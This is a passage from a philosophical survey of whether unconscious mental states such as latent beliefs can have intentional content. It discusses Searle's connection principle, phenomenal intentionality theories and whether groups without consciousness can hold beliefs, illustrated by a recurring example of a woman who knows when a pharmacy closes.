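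Searle also considers a harder case in which everyone who wants water has the same configuration of neurons, but some healthy people who have this configuration and look for water can never be conscious of wanting it because of how their brains are built. He replies that something must be blocking the configuration's usual effect, so the desire is still accessible to consciousness in principle. This reply makes the principle much weaker. If a healthy brain can block a state for life without making it inaccessible in principle, a linguist can say that our brains block the rules of grammar in the same way.

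Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?* (1994), argue that Searle has not found a version of the principle that is both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science. If he means only that we can conceive of any unconscious state being conscious, linguists can agree. They could welcome a pill that let people observe the rules of grammar at work in their own minds. If he means that some other state with the same content could be conscious, linguists can accept that too, since they consciously think about the rules they attribute to children.

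So Searle has to say that the same state could have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore doubt that this is always true. What kind of state something is depends partly on its effects, and becoming conscious changes those effects. When a word is on the tip of someone's tongue, her wrong guesses tend to have the right first letter, number of syllables and stress. One explanation is that a representation of the word is active enough to influence her guesses but not enough to bring the word to mind. If it became more active, it would have very different effects, and perhaps it would no longer be the same state. Similarly, Paul Revere's shout that the British were coming could probably not have been a whisper, although a whisper could have had the same content. Fodor and Lepore claim only that nothing Searle has said rules out unconscious states being like this, and they admit that the objection is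 technical.

Searle may be able to avoid this problem, because step 7 requires only that an unconscious state can cause a conscious thought, not that it can become one. The trace in the woman's brain can cause her to think of the closing time whether or not the trace and the thought are the same state. But then he has to say which ways of causing a thought meet this requirement.

Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, suggests that a state is potentially conscious if its being conscious is consistent with the laws of psychology. A weaker requirement would include too many states, since in the broadest sense of "possible" even an amoeba could perhaps be conscious. On Kriegel's proposal, the woman's belief is an intentional state, while the early stages of vision are not if psychological laws prevent them from becoming conscious. Searle said that the people who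 can never be conscious of wanting water still have the unconscious desire. But if a psychological law prevents people with such brains from having the conscious desire, Kriegel's proposal implies that they do not have the unconscious one either.

### Unconscious states that are doing something

Rosenthal's objection that unconscious beliefs must be more than dispositions while they affect us also bears on Searle. Prata (2018), in *Uma objeção à concepção disposicional dos fenômenos mentais inconscientes*, develops it with an example. A man absorbed in an important conversation does not notice the clock on the wall beside the other person's head, but light from it reaches his eyes and he forms the unconscious belief that it is five o'clock. He also believes that his wife will be home at six, and he wants to speak to her as soon as he can. Without thinking of any of this, he becomes anxious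 and starts to hurry the conversation.

Prata argues that the man's beliefs and desire produce his anxiety because of what they represent. They must therefore have their contents while they produce it, and not just a capacity to cause conscious thoughts with those contents. He accepts that a state may be merely dispositional as long as it plays no part in the person's mental life. On his view, the woman's belief about the pharmacy is an actual mental state if it makes her leave at twenty past five without coming to mind, though it may have been only a disposition at three o'clock.

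The example is invented, and a reader may doubt that anyone could learn the time from a clock he had not noticed. The pharmacy case raises the same issue without this difficulty. Searle can reply, as James could to Rosenthal, that the activity of the woman's neurons gets her out of her chair. Prata thinks that the content of the state would then play no part in getting her up.

He seems to be right, as Searle's comparison with household chemicals helps to show. Suppose a liquid is both a poison and a bleach. If it turns a shirt white, its capacity to poison people does not explain why, even though the same molecules are responsible for both effects. On Searle's account, the woman's unconscious belief has its content because of a capacity to produce conscious thoughts. If she leaves without having any such thought, that capacity does not explain why she left. Yet Searle took talk of unconscious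 beliefs literally because he thought such beliefs would otherwise explain nothing.

Searle might answer that the same brain state can cause both the thought and the action, so anyone who knows what she would think can predict what she will do. Attributing the belief to her would then be useful, but her action would still not depend on what the belief is about. Prata's argument, however, does not solve Quine's problem, because a state about a pharmacy stage would have made her leave at the same time.

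Georges Rey, in *Intentionality Without Consciousness*, also starts from explanation but draws a more general conclusion. He argues that our grounds for explaining things by intentional states are independent of any grounds for attributing consciousness, so there could be thoughts about cats, colours and even other thoughts, none of them conscious. In the pharmacy case, we can attribute the belief without knowing what the woman's afternoon was like for her, because the belief explains why she leaves early and why slow buses make her leave earlier still.

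Searle would say that these are our reasons for thinking she has the belief, and that he is asking what having it consists in. But if the best explanation of what she does is that she has a state about the pharmacy, that is some reason to think she has one, even if nobody can yet say what gives it its content. On Rey's view, her belief is an intentional state both at three o'clock and at twenty past five. He can also accept intentional states that could never become conscious, if we need them to explain something.

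### Information without intentional content

Someone who accepts Quine's argument could go further than Searle and deny that unconscious states are intentional at all. Kriegel describes such a view, which he learned from George Graham, who has since given it up. When a fish detects a whale and flees, its brain carries information about the whale, much as tracks in the snow carry information about a thief's route. The information explains why the fish flees, but there is no fact about whether it concerns a whale or a stage in a whale's life, and the fish would flee in either case. Perhaps latent human beliefs also carry information without having a determinate content. This would revive the actuality claim, on which every intentional state is itself conscious. At three o'clock the woman would have had information about the pharmacy but no belief about it.

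This view explains how her latent state can affect what she does. But her state is more discriminating than the fish's, because news about "the oldest shop in the street" does not affect it the way news about "the pharmacy" does. To explain her behaviour, we therefore need to say more than which shop the information concerns, but we don't need to say whether it concerns the shop or a stage of it. So her latent state seems to have some aspectual shape, though perhaps not a perfectly determinate one.

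Kriegel also examines an argument by the philosopher Colin McGinn that does not depend on indeterminacy. When someone consciously sees a laptop, her experience is directed at the laptop and also presents it *to her*. McGinn thinks the content of an unconscious state lacks this second aspect. As Kriegel develops the view, only states that have it are intentional in their own right. On this view, unconscious states are more like words on a page, which mean something because people interpret them. If the interpreter's own state is unconscious, it needs interpreting too, and the series of interpretations can end only with a conscious one.

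On this view, the woman believes something at three o'clock only in the sense that someone could usefully interpret her as believing it. That is hard to accept, since whatever makes her leave her desk would do so even if nobody ever tried to interpret her. It is also unclear what the inward-looking side is. It may be the further thought that, on Rosenthal's theory, makes a state conscious. Since that thought is usually unconscious itself, consciousness would then depend on unconscious intentionality, which is the reverse of what McGinn claims. Kriegel thinks McGinn can resist this by insisting that we are acquainted with the inward-looking side in our own experience, as we never are with anything unconscious.

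### Wakefield's account of unconscious content

In his reconstruction of Freud's argument, Wakefield left open how an unconscious brain state could have content. He takes up that question in his Berkeley dissertation, *Do Unconscious Mental States Exist?*, and concludes that Freud's argument fails. Freud held that conscious and unconscious mental states have the same nature. Conscious content is essentially determinate, so unconscious content would have to be determinate too. But Wakefield thinks Searle was right to use Quine against attempts to find determinate content in behaviour or neurons, and he extends the objection to every other account that appeals only to facts an outside observer could describe. He also rejects accounts on which an unconscious state gets its content from its causal relations to conscious ones.

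He does not accept the connection principle either, because he thinks that a capacity to cause conscious thoughts is not enough for genuine content. To see why it might not be, suppose that whenever a man is about to get a migraine, he thinks of his grandmother's darkened bedroom. Some condition of his brain then has the capacity to cause a conscious thought with a definite aspectual shape, but that condition is the start of a migraine, not a latent memory of the bedroom.

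Wakefield proposes that an unconscious brain state has content if its natural function is to represent what a particular conscious content represents. He defines a natural function as an effect for which natural selection is responsible, such as the heart's pumping of blood. The unconscious content is determinate because it is linked to a conscious content, and it is genuine because the brain state has the function of representing. The onset of a migraine is not a memory of a bedroom, because its function is not to represent bedrooms.

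Wakefield's account can presumably cover the woman's belief about pharmacy opening hours if human memory evolved to retain what people consciously learn, and if each memory gets its particular function from that general one. The brain need not have evolved to store opening hours in particular. Her belief would then be an intentional state even at three o'clock, when it is idle, because a thing keeps its function while it is not in use. The umbrella patient's memory would also be an intentional state, since he was presumably conscious of the order when the doctor gave it. It is less clear whether the account covers a belief acquired unconsciously, like Prata's belief about the time. That belief would be an intentional state only if it had the function of representing what some conscious thought represents.

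Wakefield agrees with Searle in rejecting the "deep unconscious" states of cognitive science, which have no such functional link to consciousness. But he thinks, contrary to Searle, that unconscious content belongs to a genuine level of explanation between neurons and conscious thought. This gives his view an advantage in the pharmacy case. If part of the trace's function is to represent the closing time, we can explain the woman's departure by saying that the trace performed that function, whether or not she thought of the closing time as she left.

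A supporter of Freud could object that the trace's function may be to represent when the pharmacy closes, with no reference to consciousness. Wakefield would answer that natural selection, like behaviour, cannot settle whether the trace represents pharmacies or pharmacy stages. His account therefore depends, as Searle's does, on conscious thoughts having determinate contents from which unconscious states can derive their own.

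### Does consciousness fix content?

Searle assumes that conscious thoughts have determinate contents, and that they do so because they are conscious. The first assumption needs qualification, since even the woman's conscious thought may leave open exactly when the door is locked. If conscious thoughts can be about things without being determinate in every respect, latent states should not have to meet a stricter standard. Still, it seems clear to her that she is thinking of a pharmacy and not of a stage in the history of one. Quine's linguist would have to interpret her words to find this out, but she does not.

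The fact that she knows what she means does not show that her experience makes the thought about a pharmacy. A woman in another town could have exactly the same experience at twenty past five, with the same words running through her mind and the same image of a green cross over a door, but be thinking of a different pharmacy because she read a different notice. Each woman knows which pharmacy she means without working it out, even though their thoughts differ because of their pasts and not their experiences. Searle could say that the past determines which shop each woman is thinking of, while consciousness determines that she thinks of it as a pharmacy. But he cannot establish this just by pointing out that she knows what she means.

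Kriegel presents Searle with a dilemma. If some natural relation between a person's brain and her surroundings makes her conscious thought be about rabbits rather than rabbit stages, there is no obvious reason why her unconscious states could not stand in the same relation to rabbits. If no natural relation does this, the thought gets its content from something supernatural, which few philosophers would accept.

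Searle regards consciousness as a biological feature of the brain, like digestion in the stomach, so he can reply that it fixes content and is natural without being a relation to anything outside the head. But he does not explain how it fixes content. Fodor and Lepore complain that his only argument for choosing consciousness is that he can think of nothing else that would distinguish genuine intentionality from the as-if kind, and that he has given no reason why it should not be relative humidity instead. This is a little unfair, since people do seem to know what they mean when they think consciously, and humidity has nothing to do with that. Searle still needs an account of how an experience could be about pharmacies and not pharmacy stages, which defenders of phenomenal intentionality try to provide.

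## Phenomenal intentionality and what it says of unconscious belief

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality start with perception to explain how consciousness could fix content. If someone has an experience with a reddish, cubical character, she seems to represent a red cube just by having it, without anyone needing to interpret it for her.

A state has phenomenal intentionality if it is about something in virtue of its phenomenal character. According to the phenomenal intentionality theory, all *original* intentionality is of this kind. A state with original intentionality does not get its content from anything else that already has content. A stop sign means "stop" because people take it to, so it has only derived content.

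The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three strengths of the view. On the strong version, every intentional state gets its content from its own phenomenal character or that of the subject's other states. On the weak version, only some do, and the content of the rest may not depend on consciousness at all. Most defenders hold the moderate version described earlier, on which the remaining intentional states get their content at least partly from phenomenal ones. The woman's belief at three o'clock is a problem for the strong and moderate versions, because there was nothing it was like for her to have it.

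### Why experience might be the source of content

Horgan and Tienson (2002) oppose a separation of phenomenal character from intentionality that was long common among philosophers of mind. On that view, pains and colour sensations have a phenomenal character but are not about anything, while beliefs and desires are about things, but not because of what it is like to have them. In one of Horgan and Tienson's examples, someone sees a red pen on a table with a chair behind it. The red looks like a property of the pen, and the pen looks nearer than the chair. These appearances seem to be part of what the experience is like.

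Mendelovici, in *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, argues that we cannot conceive of someone having a bluish experience without representing blueness. She also mentions the brain in a vat. Suppose a computer gives a brain experiences just like an ordinary person's, although the brain has never had any contact with pens or tables. The world would still seem a certain way to the brain. If so, experience is enough for some intentionality, even without the usual causal connections to things outside.

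A philosopher who thinks that content depends on such connections may not share this intuition about the brain. And even if experience and content always go together, the experience may not explain the content. Representationalists hold that an experience has its phenomenal character *because* it represents things in a certain way. They can agree that a reddish, cubical experience always represents a red cube, while allowing that other states can represent things without being conscious.

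The case of seeing a red cube also does not easily extend to thoughts, such as the thought that the pharmacy closes at six. Defenders who want to cover thoughts often compare hearing a sentence with and without understanding the language. The sounds may be the same, but the experiences seem different, which suggests that understanding has a phenomenal character of its own. Critics attribute the difference to the images, feelings and shifts of attention that come with understanding. Defenders also disagree about whether thoughts have phenomenal intentionality. Pitt thinks they do, whereas Brian Loar and Adam Pautz effectively limit it to perception and other sensory states.

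Another argument for the theory is that it gives the right contents in cases where its rivals do not. Defenders often cite colour experiences. The ways surfaces reflect light reliably cause these experiences, but the experiences seem to represent simple colours that are nothing like patterns of reflected light. Defenders also claim that phenomenal character settles whether a thought is about rabbits or stages of rabbits, the kind of question Quine raised.

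But Mendelovici admits that the phenomenal character of a conscious thought often doesn't determine everything we take the thought to mean. When a philosopher thinks that the mental supervenes on the physical, she may have in mind only the word "supervenes", an image of one thing above another, and a rough sense of dependence. Likewise, when the woman thinks of the pharmacy's closing time at twenty past five, her experience may contain only a few words and a green cross. Much of what she means by "pharmacy" must then come from something other than that experience, so a defender of phenomenal intentionality needs an account of derived content even for her conscious thoughts.

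### Crane and Pitt on conscious belief

Some philosophers avoid the problem of latent beliefs by denying that there are any. Pitt reached this position in a dispute with Crane, who thinks only unconscious states are beliefs.

In *Unconscious Belief and Conscious Thought*, Crane argues that persistence is essential to belief. A creature that took things to be so only while it perceived them would have to learn every fact about its surroundings afresh. We keep our beliefs when we fall asleep or turn to another subject, but a conscious episode ends when we turn to something else, so Crane concludes that it cannot be a belief. He compares the way judgement relates to belief with the way decision relates to intention. Deciding to leave early is an event that forms an intention, which lasts until the person leaves. He also observes that nobody talks about "occurrent knowledge", although knowledge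 guides action much as belief does.

On Crane's view, the woman believes all afternoon that the pharmacy closes at six, and her belief never becomes conscious. If the closing time comes to mind at twenty past five, she has a conscious thought that reveals to her what she already believed.

Pitt (2016) replies in *Conscious Belief* that some beliefs are brief. A person may consciously accept something, act on it, and then forget it or change her mind. If the woman thinks for a moment that it is Sunday and reaches for her phone to check, it seems natural to say that she briefly believed it.

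Pitt's main objection is that Crane cannot hold three of his views together. Crane is sympathetic to the idea that conscious thoughts get their contents from their phenomenal character. He also says that beliefs can have the same contents as conscious thoughts, and that beliefs are unconscious dispositions. But unconscious dispositions have no phenomenal character, so they cannot get those contents from it. Pitt resolves this by denying that beliefs are unconscious. Crane's later claim that beliefs have less determinate contents than conscious thoughts suggests that he would rather give up the view that their contents can be the same. In *The Limits of the Doxastic*, Crane and Farkas (2022) also question the assumption that unconscious states have much the same structure as conscious judgements.

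According to Pitt, only a disposition to believe lasts through the afternoon. Saying that a woman in dreamless sleep believes something is like saying that she sings well, which means that she is good at it when she does sing. He adds that a computer's hard drive contains no photographs, only dispositions to produce them on a screen or on paper. Pitt still recognises a difference between what someone has consciously accepted and what she has never considered. The woman once accepted that the pharmacy closes at six, so we have specific evidence that she would affirm this. We have only general evidence that she would affirm that it closes before nine, which she has never considered.

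Both philosophers therefore accept that there is a lasting condition and a passing conscious episode, and they disagree about which to call a belief. Crane thinks this disagreement is more than verbal, because the condition survives sleep and the episode does not. Their more important disagreement here is about whether the lasting condition represents anything. Crane thinks it does, and Pitt does not.

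A problem for Pitt's view is that it implies the woman was in no state at three o'clock that was true or false of the pharmacy. If she leaves at twenty past five without thinking of the closing time, she has no belief about it then either. The comparison with singing does not help Pitt, since a singer's ability has no effect while she is silent. The hard drive is a better comparison. A program can sort stored pictures by the faces in them without displaying any, so the stored data can serve some of the purposes of photographs. Pitt could reply that the data still lack the colours and shapes of a photograph. That is a good reason to deny that the data are photographs, because photographs are things to look at. A similar reply would be a good reason to deny that stored beliefs are beliefs only if having a belief were also a matter of how something appears.

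### Derived content

Other defenders say that latent beliefs have contents, but that these contents come from conscious states. On Searle's version, a latent state has its content because it can cause conscious thoughts. Coleman (2022), in *Intentionality, Qualia, and the Stream of Unconsciousness*, objects that this is like saying a bomb with an unlit fuse is already exploding, in a sense, because it would explode if someone lit it. He says nobody has given another example in which being disposed to produce something is a way of already having it.

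A stop sign seems to be a partial counterexample. On an empty road at night, it still means "stop" because drivers are disposed to take it that way, so dispositions can give a thing content even while nobody is thinking about it. But the sign on the empty road affects no one, whereas the woman's belief can make her get up from her chair before anyone has a conscious thought about the pharmacy.

Horgan and Tienson, along with Loar, appeal to a wider range of connections. On their approach, the woman's latent belief gets its content from its functional relations to many conscious states. It came from her conscious reading of the notice, would produce a conscious answer to a colleague's question, and would make her feel surprised at a locked door. This fits how we ordinarily decide what people believe. But it gives organisation a large role, because the belief's relations to other states determine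 which content it gets. A defender therefore has to explain why these relations can pass on content from conscious states but could never produce content without those states.

Kriegel and Pautz think derived content comes from interpretation. On Kriegel's version, the woman believes that the pharmacy closes at six if a possible ideal interpreter would consciously attribute this belief to her. Mendelovici objects that when we assign a content to something, it has that content only for us. If the woman decides that her pen will stand for the person with the longest hair on Earth, it stands for that person to her and to anyone who accepts her decision, but it need not represent anything to anybody else. Similarly, an interpreter's attribution might make the woman's state about the pharmacy for the interpreter but not for her.

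Mendelovici proposes instead that we interpret ourselves. She compares standing beliefs to the light in a refrigerator, which is on whenever we open the door to look. We cannot learn by introspection whether our beliefs are there when we are not looking for them. She thinks they are, but only because we ascribe them to ourselves.

No one needs to make this ascription consciously. The woman only needs to be disposed to accept the content as her own when she considers it. Mendelovici thinks the content belongs to the woman as a whole rather than to a particular trace in her brain, as a moral belongs to a story rather than to any one sentence. At three o'clock, the woman believed that the pharmacy closes at six because she would have accepted this if she had thought about it. Mendelovici calls beliefs self-verifying fictions, because we make them up and thereby make it true that we have them.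 She adds that exactly what we believe may be indeterminate, since we might explain our meaning differently on different occasions. The woman might say one day that "closes" refers to the locked door and another day that it refers to the last prescription.

This account works well for beliefs that people readily acknowledge. It works less well for Freud's umbrella patient, who does not recognise the doctor's order as his reason, or for a man who denies that he resents his brother. Mendelovici discusses a similar case, in which someone sincerely supports equality but regularly overlooks candidates from a certain group. She says the person may have a "trait-belief", a set of dispositions that we can usefully describe by citing a content, even though the dispositions need not represent anything. She also allows that internal states without contents in her strict sense may explain what people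 do.

So if the woman leaves without thinking of the closing time, an internal state may cause her to leave without being about the pharmacy. The belief Mendelovici attributes to her would still make her departure reasonable. But we normally think that a reason for which someone acts helps to cause the action, so we would like a single state both to cause her departure and to make it reasonable.

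### Phenomenal qualities without awareness

Coleman thinks that the phenomenal intentionality theory and Freud are both largely right. He argues from three claims: mental states are essentially intentional, as Brentano held; intentionality comes from the qualities we know from conscious experience; and some mental states are unconscious, as Freud held. Coleman concludes that the same qualities can also exist unconsciously. He calls them mental qualities because the word "phenomenal" suggests consciousness.

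Coleman suggests that the colour qualities in a person's mind might remain when she is no longer aware of them, as naive realists think a sunset keeps its colours when everyone shuts their eyes. He also borrows Leopold Stubenberg's comparison with a reel of film, whose frames are just as colourful when the projector is off.

Many philosophers think it is incoherent to suppose that the qualities of experience could exist without consciousness. Galen Strawson argues that they can no more do so than the bending of a branch can exist without a branch. Coleman answers that this assumes only consciousness can have such qualities, whereas many things besides branches can bend. Charles Siewert points out that experiences of yellow and blue differ in how things look to the person. Coleman replies that something's looking yellow may involve both a quality and awareness of it, so the quality might exist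 without the awareness. He also asks why Searle, who treats conscious qualities as ordinary features of the brain, thinks unconscious ones would require dualism.

These replies make it harder to dismiss unconscious qualities as a contradiction, but they give us no reason to believe that such qualities exist. Coleman's positive case rests on what unconscious states do. In *The Ins and Outs of Conscious Belief*, he rejects Crane's claim that beliefs are never conscious and sketches how belief states could be part of the stream of consciousness. Against Pitt, he argues along Freudian lines that some beliefs are active while unconscious. An ordinary case is D. H. Mellor's example of a man whose belief about the traffic guides his steps through the streets. If such a belief has content, and only mental qualities can supply content, it must have mental qualities.

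Coleman also asks how conscious and unconscious states could work together if only the conscious ones had content. When the woman reads the email about the roadworks, her conscious thought that the buses will be slow combines with an unconscious state that supplies the closing time. Her decision to leave earlier makes sense given both facts. If the unconscious state had no content, it is hard to see how it could combine so aptly with her thought.

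Pitt could say that two of her brain states interacted, one of which accompanied or constituted a conscious thought. But if that fully explains what she did, the content of her conscious thought about the buses seems to have made no more difference to her action than the latent state's supposed content. Pitt would have to explain why content makes a difference in one case and is unnecessary in the other.

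On Coleman's account, the woman's belief at twenty past five has the same content-giving qualities as a conscious thought about the closing time, but she is not aware of them. His argument is weaker for her belief at three o'clock, when it is idle. If the belief has these qualities even then, presumably everything else she knows has them too, and it is hard to see what evidence could support that.

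Coleman accepts unconscious qualities and so gives up the idea that content depends on consciousness. He said in an earlier talk, *Unconscious Qualities as the Basis of Content* (2014), that consciousness has little or nothing to do with fixing content. A defender of the connection could say instead that there is something it is like to be in some unconscious states, although the person cannot tell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists David Bourget, Pitt and Mendelovici among those who think that some states involved in early vision or language processing might have phenomenal intentionality of which we are unaware. Applying this view to the pharmacy belief would preserve the link between content and consciousness, but only by supposing that the woman had an experience she knew nothing about. Freud's complaint about a consciousness unknown to its owner would then apply.

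### Starting with unconscious representation

In *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, Piccinini calls the phenomenal intentionality theory a nonstarter as a general account, because much intentionality is obviously unconscious. He recommends explaining unconscious intentionality first and adding consciousness later, where we need it to explain conscious thought.

He favours a theory on which intentional states are internal representations with suitable functional roles and semantic contents. In the pharmacy case, the functional role is the state's part in the woman's reasoning and action, and the semantic content is that the pharmacy closes at six. Such theories usually explain content at least partly by how an internal state tracks things in the environment. They can also explain error, since a state whose function is to track opening hours can fail to do so when the hours change.

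This approach easily explains why the woman left, but it is harder to explain what gives her state its content. The pharmacy's hours helped cause the state, but so did a notice, the light it reflected, and a pattern of activity in her eyes. A causal theory has to explain why the state is about the hours and not about one of these other causes. Theorists have proposed several solutions, many of which appeal to biological function, but Piccinini grants that a complete account is still some way off.

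He was responding to a paper in which Mendelovici and Bourget say that philosophers have made little progress in explaining intentionality naturalistically. Mendelovici answered in the comments on his post. She accepts that psychologists and neuroscientists use a notion of representation and that researchers can make progress in explaining it. But she and Bourget want to explain the aboutness that people notice when they think that two plus two is four or see a blue cup. A theorist who begins with unconscious states may be explaining something else. She says that showing these states can misrepresent is not enough, because a state could have abstract features like that without having intentionality.

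Piccinini starts with unconscious states because he thinks their intentionality is obvious, but Pitt denies that it is. Mendelovici's warning is therefore fair, though it does not show that Piccinini has changed the subject. She does not claim that it does, and she allows that intentionality might turn out to be the same thing as the representation that scientists study.

### How the similarity argument bears on the dispute

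Mendelovici's definition of intentionality gives the two sides some common ground. She identifies it by example, as the feature we notice in our conscious thoughts and perceptions, and leaves open whether unconscious states share it. Both sides can therefore ask whether the woman's latent state has the same feature as her conscious thought without first agreeing on what that feature is.

The similarity argument helps to answer this question if we treat the likeness as evidence. The latent state resembles the conscious thought in its role in inference and its effects on action, as well as in being able to be mistaken. A philosopher who says that the latent state is about nothing should explain why it behaves so much as if it were about the pharmacy. Piccinini can use this evidence to support his starting point, which he otherwise only asserts. He cannot use the strong reading of the kind premise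 to support it, because his opponents reject the claim that organisation is enough for intentionality.

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality can use the argument too. Coleman needs a reason to accept Freud's claim that there are unconscious mental states, and the modest reading provides one. He can take the similarity between conscious and latent states as a sign that latent states have contents, while insisting that mental qualities, and not organisation, supply those contents. How well this works depends on what mental qualities are. Coleman allows that we may identify them either by their functional roles or by the intrinsic character we know from experience. If we identify them by their roles, similar organisation is direct evidence for them, but his view becomes hard to distinguish from the kind premise. If we identify them by their intrinsic character, the evidence is much less direct,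 because two states might do the same things without sharing any such character.

Pitt can reverse Coleman's reasoning. If only phenomenal character can give a state content, and latent states have no phenomenal character, then latent states have no content, however similar their organisation is to that of conscious states. This argument is valid, but its first premise is much stronger than what the red cube example suggests, which is that phenomenal character is enough for *some* intentionality. The example leaves open whether something else could also be enough, so someone can accept what it shows about perception and still hold that the woman believed all afternoon that the pharmacy closed at six. To rule that out, Pitt has to rely on the claim that only phenomenal character can make content determinate, and on Quine's doubts that anything else could.

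## From a conscious person's latent states to subjects with no consciousness

Freud's argument compares a person's latent states with that same person's conscious states. The woman's latent belief about the pharmacy resembles a conscious thought that she has had and could have again. A subject that is never conscious has no conscious thoughts, so to extend the argument to such a subject, we would have to compare its states with someone else's conscious states.

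Extending the argument to subjects with no consciousness requires an extra premise, which we can call the transfer premise: if a state has the same organisation as another subject's conscious intentional states, it is also intentional, even if its own subject is never conscious. Freud did not need this premise because his patients were conscious.

The strong reading of the kind premise implies the transfer premise. The modest reading supports it much less, because all the evidence for that reading comes from conscious people. Similarly, someone who has only seen candles burn on Earth has good evidence that a candle will burn in the next room, but not that one will burn on the Moon.

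Freud's comparison with our knowledge of other people does not fill the gap in the argument. When we infer from a colleague's behaviour that she has beliefs, we also infer that she is conscious. The transfer premise requires us to attribute beliefs to a subject while denying that it is conscious.

### A belief that no member holds

Groups are a natural test, because people often attribute beliefs to them and few think that they are conscious. Suppose the pharmacy's three partners are deciding whether to stay open until eight. They agree that late opening will pay if, and only if, enough customers come in the evening, the staff will work late and the wholesaler will change its delivery times. Each partner doubts a different one of these conditions. When they vote on each condition separately, all three pass by two to one, so the partnership concludes that late opening will pay. It hires an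 assistant and tells the bank to expect higher takings, although every partner privately expects late opening to lose money.

If the partnership believes that late opening will pay, it holds a belief that none of its members shares. Overgaard and Salice (2019) report in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis* that several philosophers think this is possible. Margaret Gilbert holds that a group can believe something even when everyone in it believes the opposite. Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group can combine its members' attitudes into a single system of its own. Most defenders of group belief doubt or deny that groups have experiences. *What it might be like to be a group agent* compares corporate agents to zombies for this reason.

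Others say that the partnership only *accepts* that late opening will pay. *Group Belief* takes this view of cases where a group adopts a position that none of its members believes. L. Jonathan Cohen distinguishes accepting something, which is adopting a policy of treating it as true, from believing it, which is being disposed to feel that it is true. The partners have certainly adopted a policy. But defining belief as a disposition to feel already rules out belief in any group without feelings, so the definition needs further defence.

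According to Overgaard and Salice, defenders of group belief often rely on a parity principle, which says that if certain conditions are enough for a kind of mental state in one system, they are normally enough in another, unless the systems differ in a way that matters. Pointing out that one is a person and the other a group is not sufficient. The principle seems reasonable, but it yields the transfer premise only if we know which conditions are enough in a person. We cannot learn from the woman's case whether her state's organisation is enough by itself, or only in someone who has a conscious life.

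### The argument from endorsement

Overgaard and Salice argue that a group without consciousness believes nothing:

1. A subject believes something only if it takes it to be true, or *endorses* it.
2. A subject endorses something only if it is disposed to judge consciously that it is true.
3. A group without consciousness has no disposition to make conscious judgements.
4. So a group without consciousness has no beliefs.

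The disposition need only show itself in the right circumstances, such as when the subject is awake, is considering the question and is not deceiving herself. So the woman has it at three o'clock and while she sleeps. Overgaard (2019), in *Can groups believe that p?*, applies the argument to football and concludes that a goalkeeper can believe things but his team cannot unless there is a team consciousness. Unlike Searle's connection principle, the argument concerns only belief, so even if it succeeds, a group might have other kinds of intentional states.

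Overgaard and Salice defend the second step by asking what else endorsement could be. Neither representing something as true nor drawing conclusions from it is enough, because a mathematician may do both with a claim she assumes in order to refute it. To show that behaviour is not enough either, they borrow William Alston's example of a military commander who does not know where the enemy is. He assumes that the enemy has taken a nearby hill and gives the orders that would make sense if it had. He may act just like someone who believes this, although he has no settled view.

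They also find it barely coherent that someone could endorse a claim without this disposition. Suppose a woman is alert, her memory is working, and she considers carefully whether the pharmacy closes at six, but it never seems true to her that it does. Surely she does not believe it. Similarly, they say, someone who is never disposed to enjoy the taste of chilli does not like it, even if eating it produces activity in a pleasure centre in the brain.

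This is persuasive about people. But the search for alternatives covers each candidate separately, and a functionalist, who holds that a belief is whatever state plays a certain causal role, can combine them. The mathematician draws conclusions from her assumption but will not act on it. The commander acts on his, but presumably he would also send out scouts, keep troops in reserve and tell a superior that he does not know where the enemy is. If the partnership tries late opening for a month and sets money aside in case the plan fails, its state resembles the commander's. If it signs a five-year lease on larger premises because it is counting on the extra income, its state looks much more like a belief.

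Repressed beliefs also seem to be counterexamples to the second step. Overgaard and Salice reply, much as Searle does, that repression may block a disposition without removing it. Alternatively, it may remove the disposition whenever the person starts to think about the matter, so she temporarily loses the belief. Suppose a man has repressed the belief that his brother cheated him, and he becomes sarcastic whenever anyone raises the subject. On the second reply, oddly, he would lack the belief at exactly the times when it seems to affect what he says.

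Gilbert and Pilchman object that conditions on human belief need not apply to groups. Overgaard and Salice answer with an example from grammar. A native English speaker can tell that "Many times have I told him" is grammatical, and perhaps something in her represents the rule that makes it so. But if someone asks whether she believes the rule, she has no answer. Overgaard and Salice argue that if groups can have beliefs without being disposed to make conscious judgements, then by parity her grammatical states are beliefs too.

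That depends on what else group belief requires. The speaker's rule affects little beyond which sentences sound right to her, whereas the partnership uses its conclusion to hire, borrow and answer questions. Overgaard and Salice say that states like the speaker's could in principle have much richer connections. But if the rule guided her reasoning on other subjects and she could state it when asked, it would no longer be obvious that she did not believe it.

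### Whether access is enough

The partnership can put late opening on the agenda, consult its accounts and reaffirm its conclusion. Defenders of group belief can therefore say that the only consciousness believers need is access consciousness, and that groups may have it. List says that groups certainly can have it.

Overgaard and Salice doubt that a subject with no experiences could have access consciousness. Access consciousness might turn out to be the same thing as phenomenal consciousness, as water is the same thing as H2O, or it might depend on it. Block cites a patient who considers himself blind but "just knows" which words are in one part of his visual field. Even if the patient has access to the words without experiencing them, he has many other experiences, and Block himself denies that a creature with none could be access-conscious. But this reply is partly about the word "consciousness".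 A defender of group belief could give up the word and say only that a believer must be able to use its beliefs in reasoning, report and action.

Their other reply avoids this problem. Jack believes penguins live at the South Pole. While he looks for a beer in the fridge, this belief may be ready for use, but he is not thinking about penguins. Suppose making a conscious judgement only meant having another state with the same content ready for use. Jack could then have both states and still not be thinking about penguins. Overgaard and Salice conclude that experience is the missing element.

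But being ready for use also differs from being in use. When the partnership applies for a loan on the basis of its expected takings, it is using its conclusion. Overgaard and Salice could say that this is not *conscious* use, which is true if "conscious" means "experienced". They would then need to show why belief requires a disposition to experience a judgement, rather than just a disposition to use its content in settling a question. They admit they have not shown that experience is the only possible answer, and they leave it to their opponents to suggest another.

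### Rationality and conviction

Smithies (2012), in *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, denies beliefs to subjects without consciousness for a different reason. He thinks a zombie could have other intentional states, because some of ours seem not to depend on consciousness. In one visual illusion, people misperceive the size of a coin but still open their fingers to the right width when they reach for it. Smithies infers that an unconscious visual system represents the size correctly, although psychologists dispute how much the illusion affects the grip. He adds that bees and desert ants presumably have perceptual systems that guide complex behaviour, whether or not these insects are conscious.

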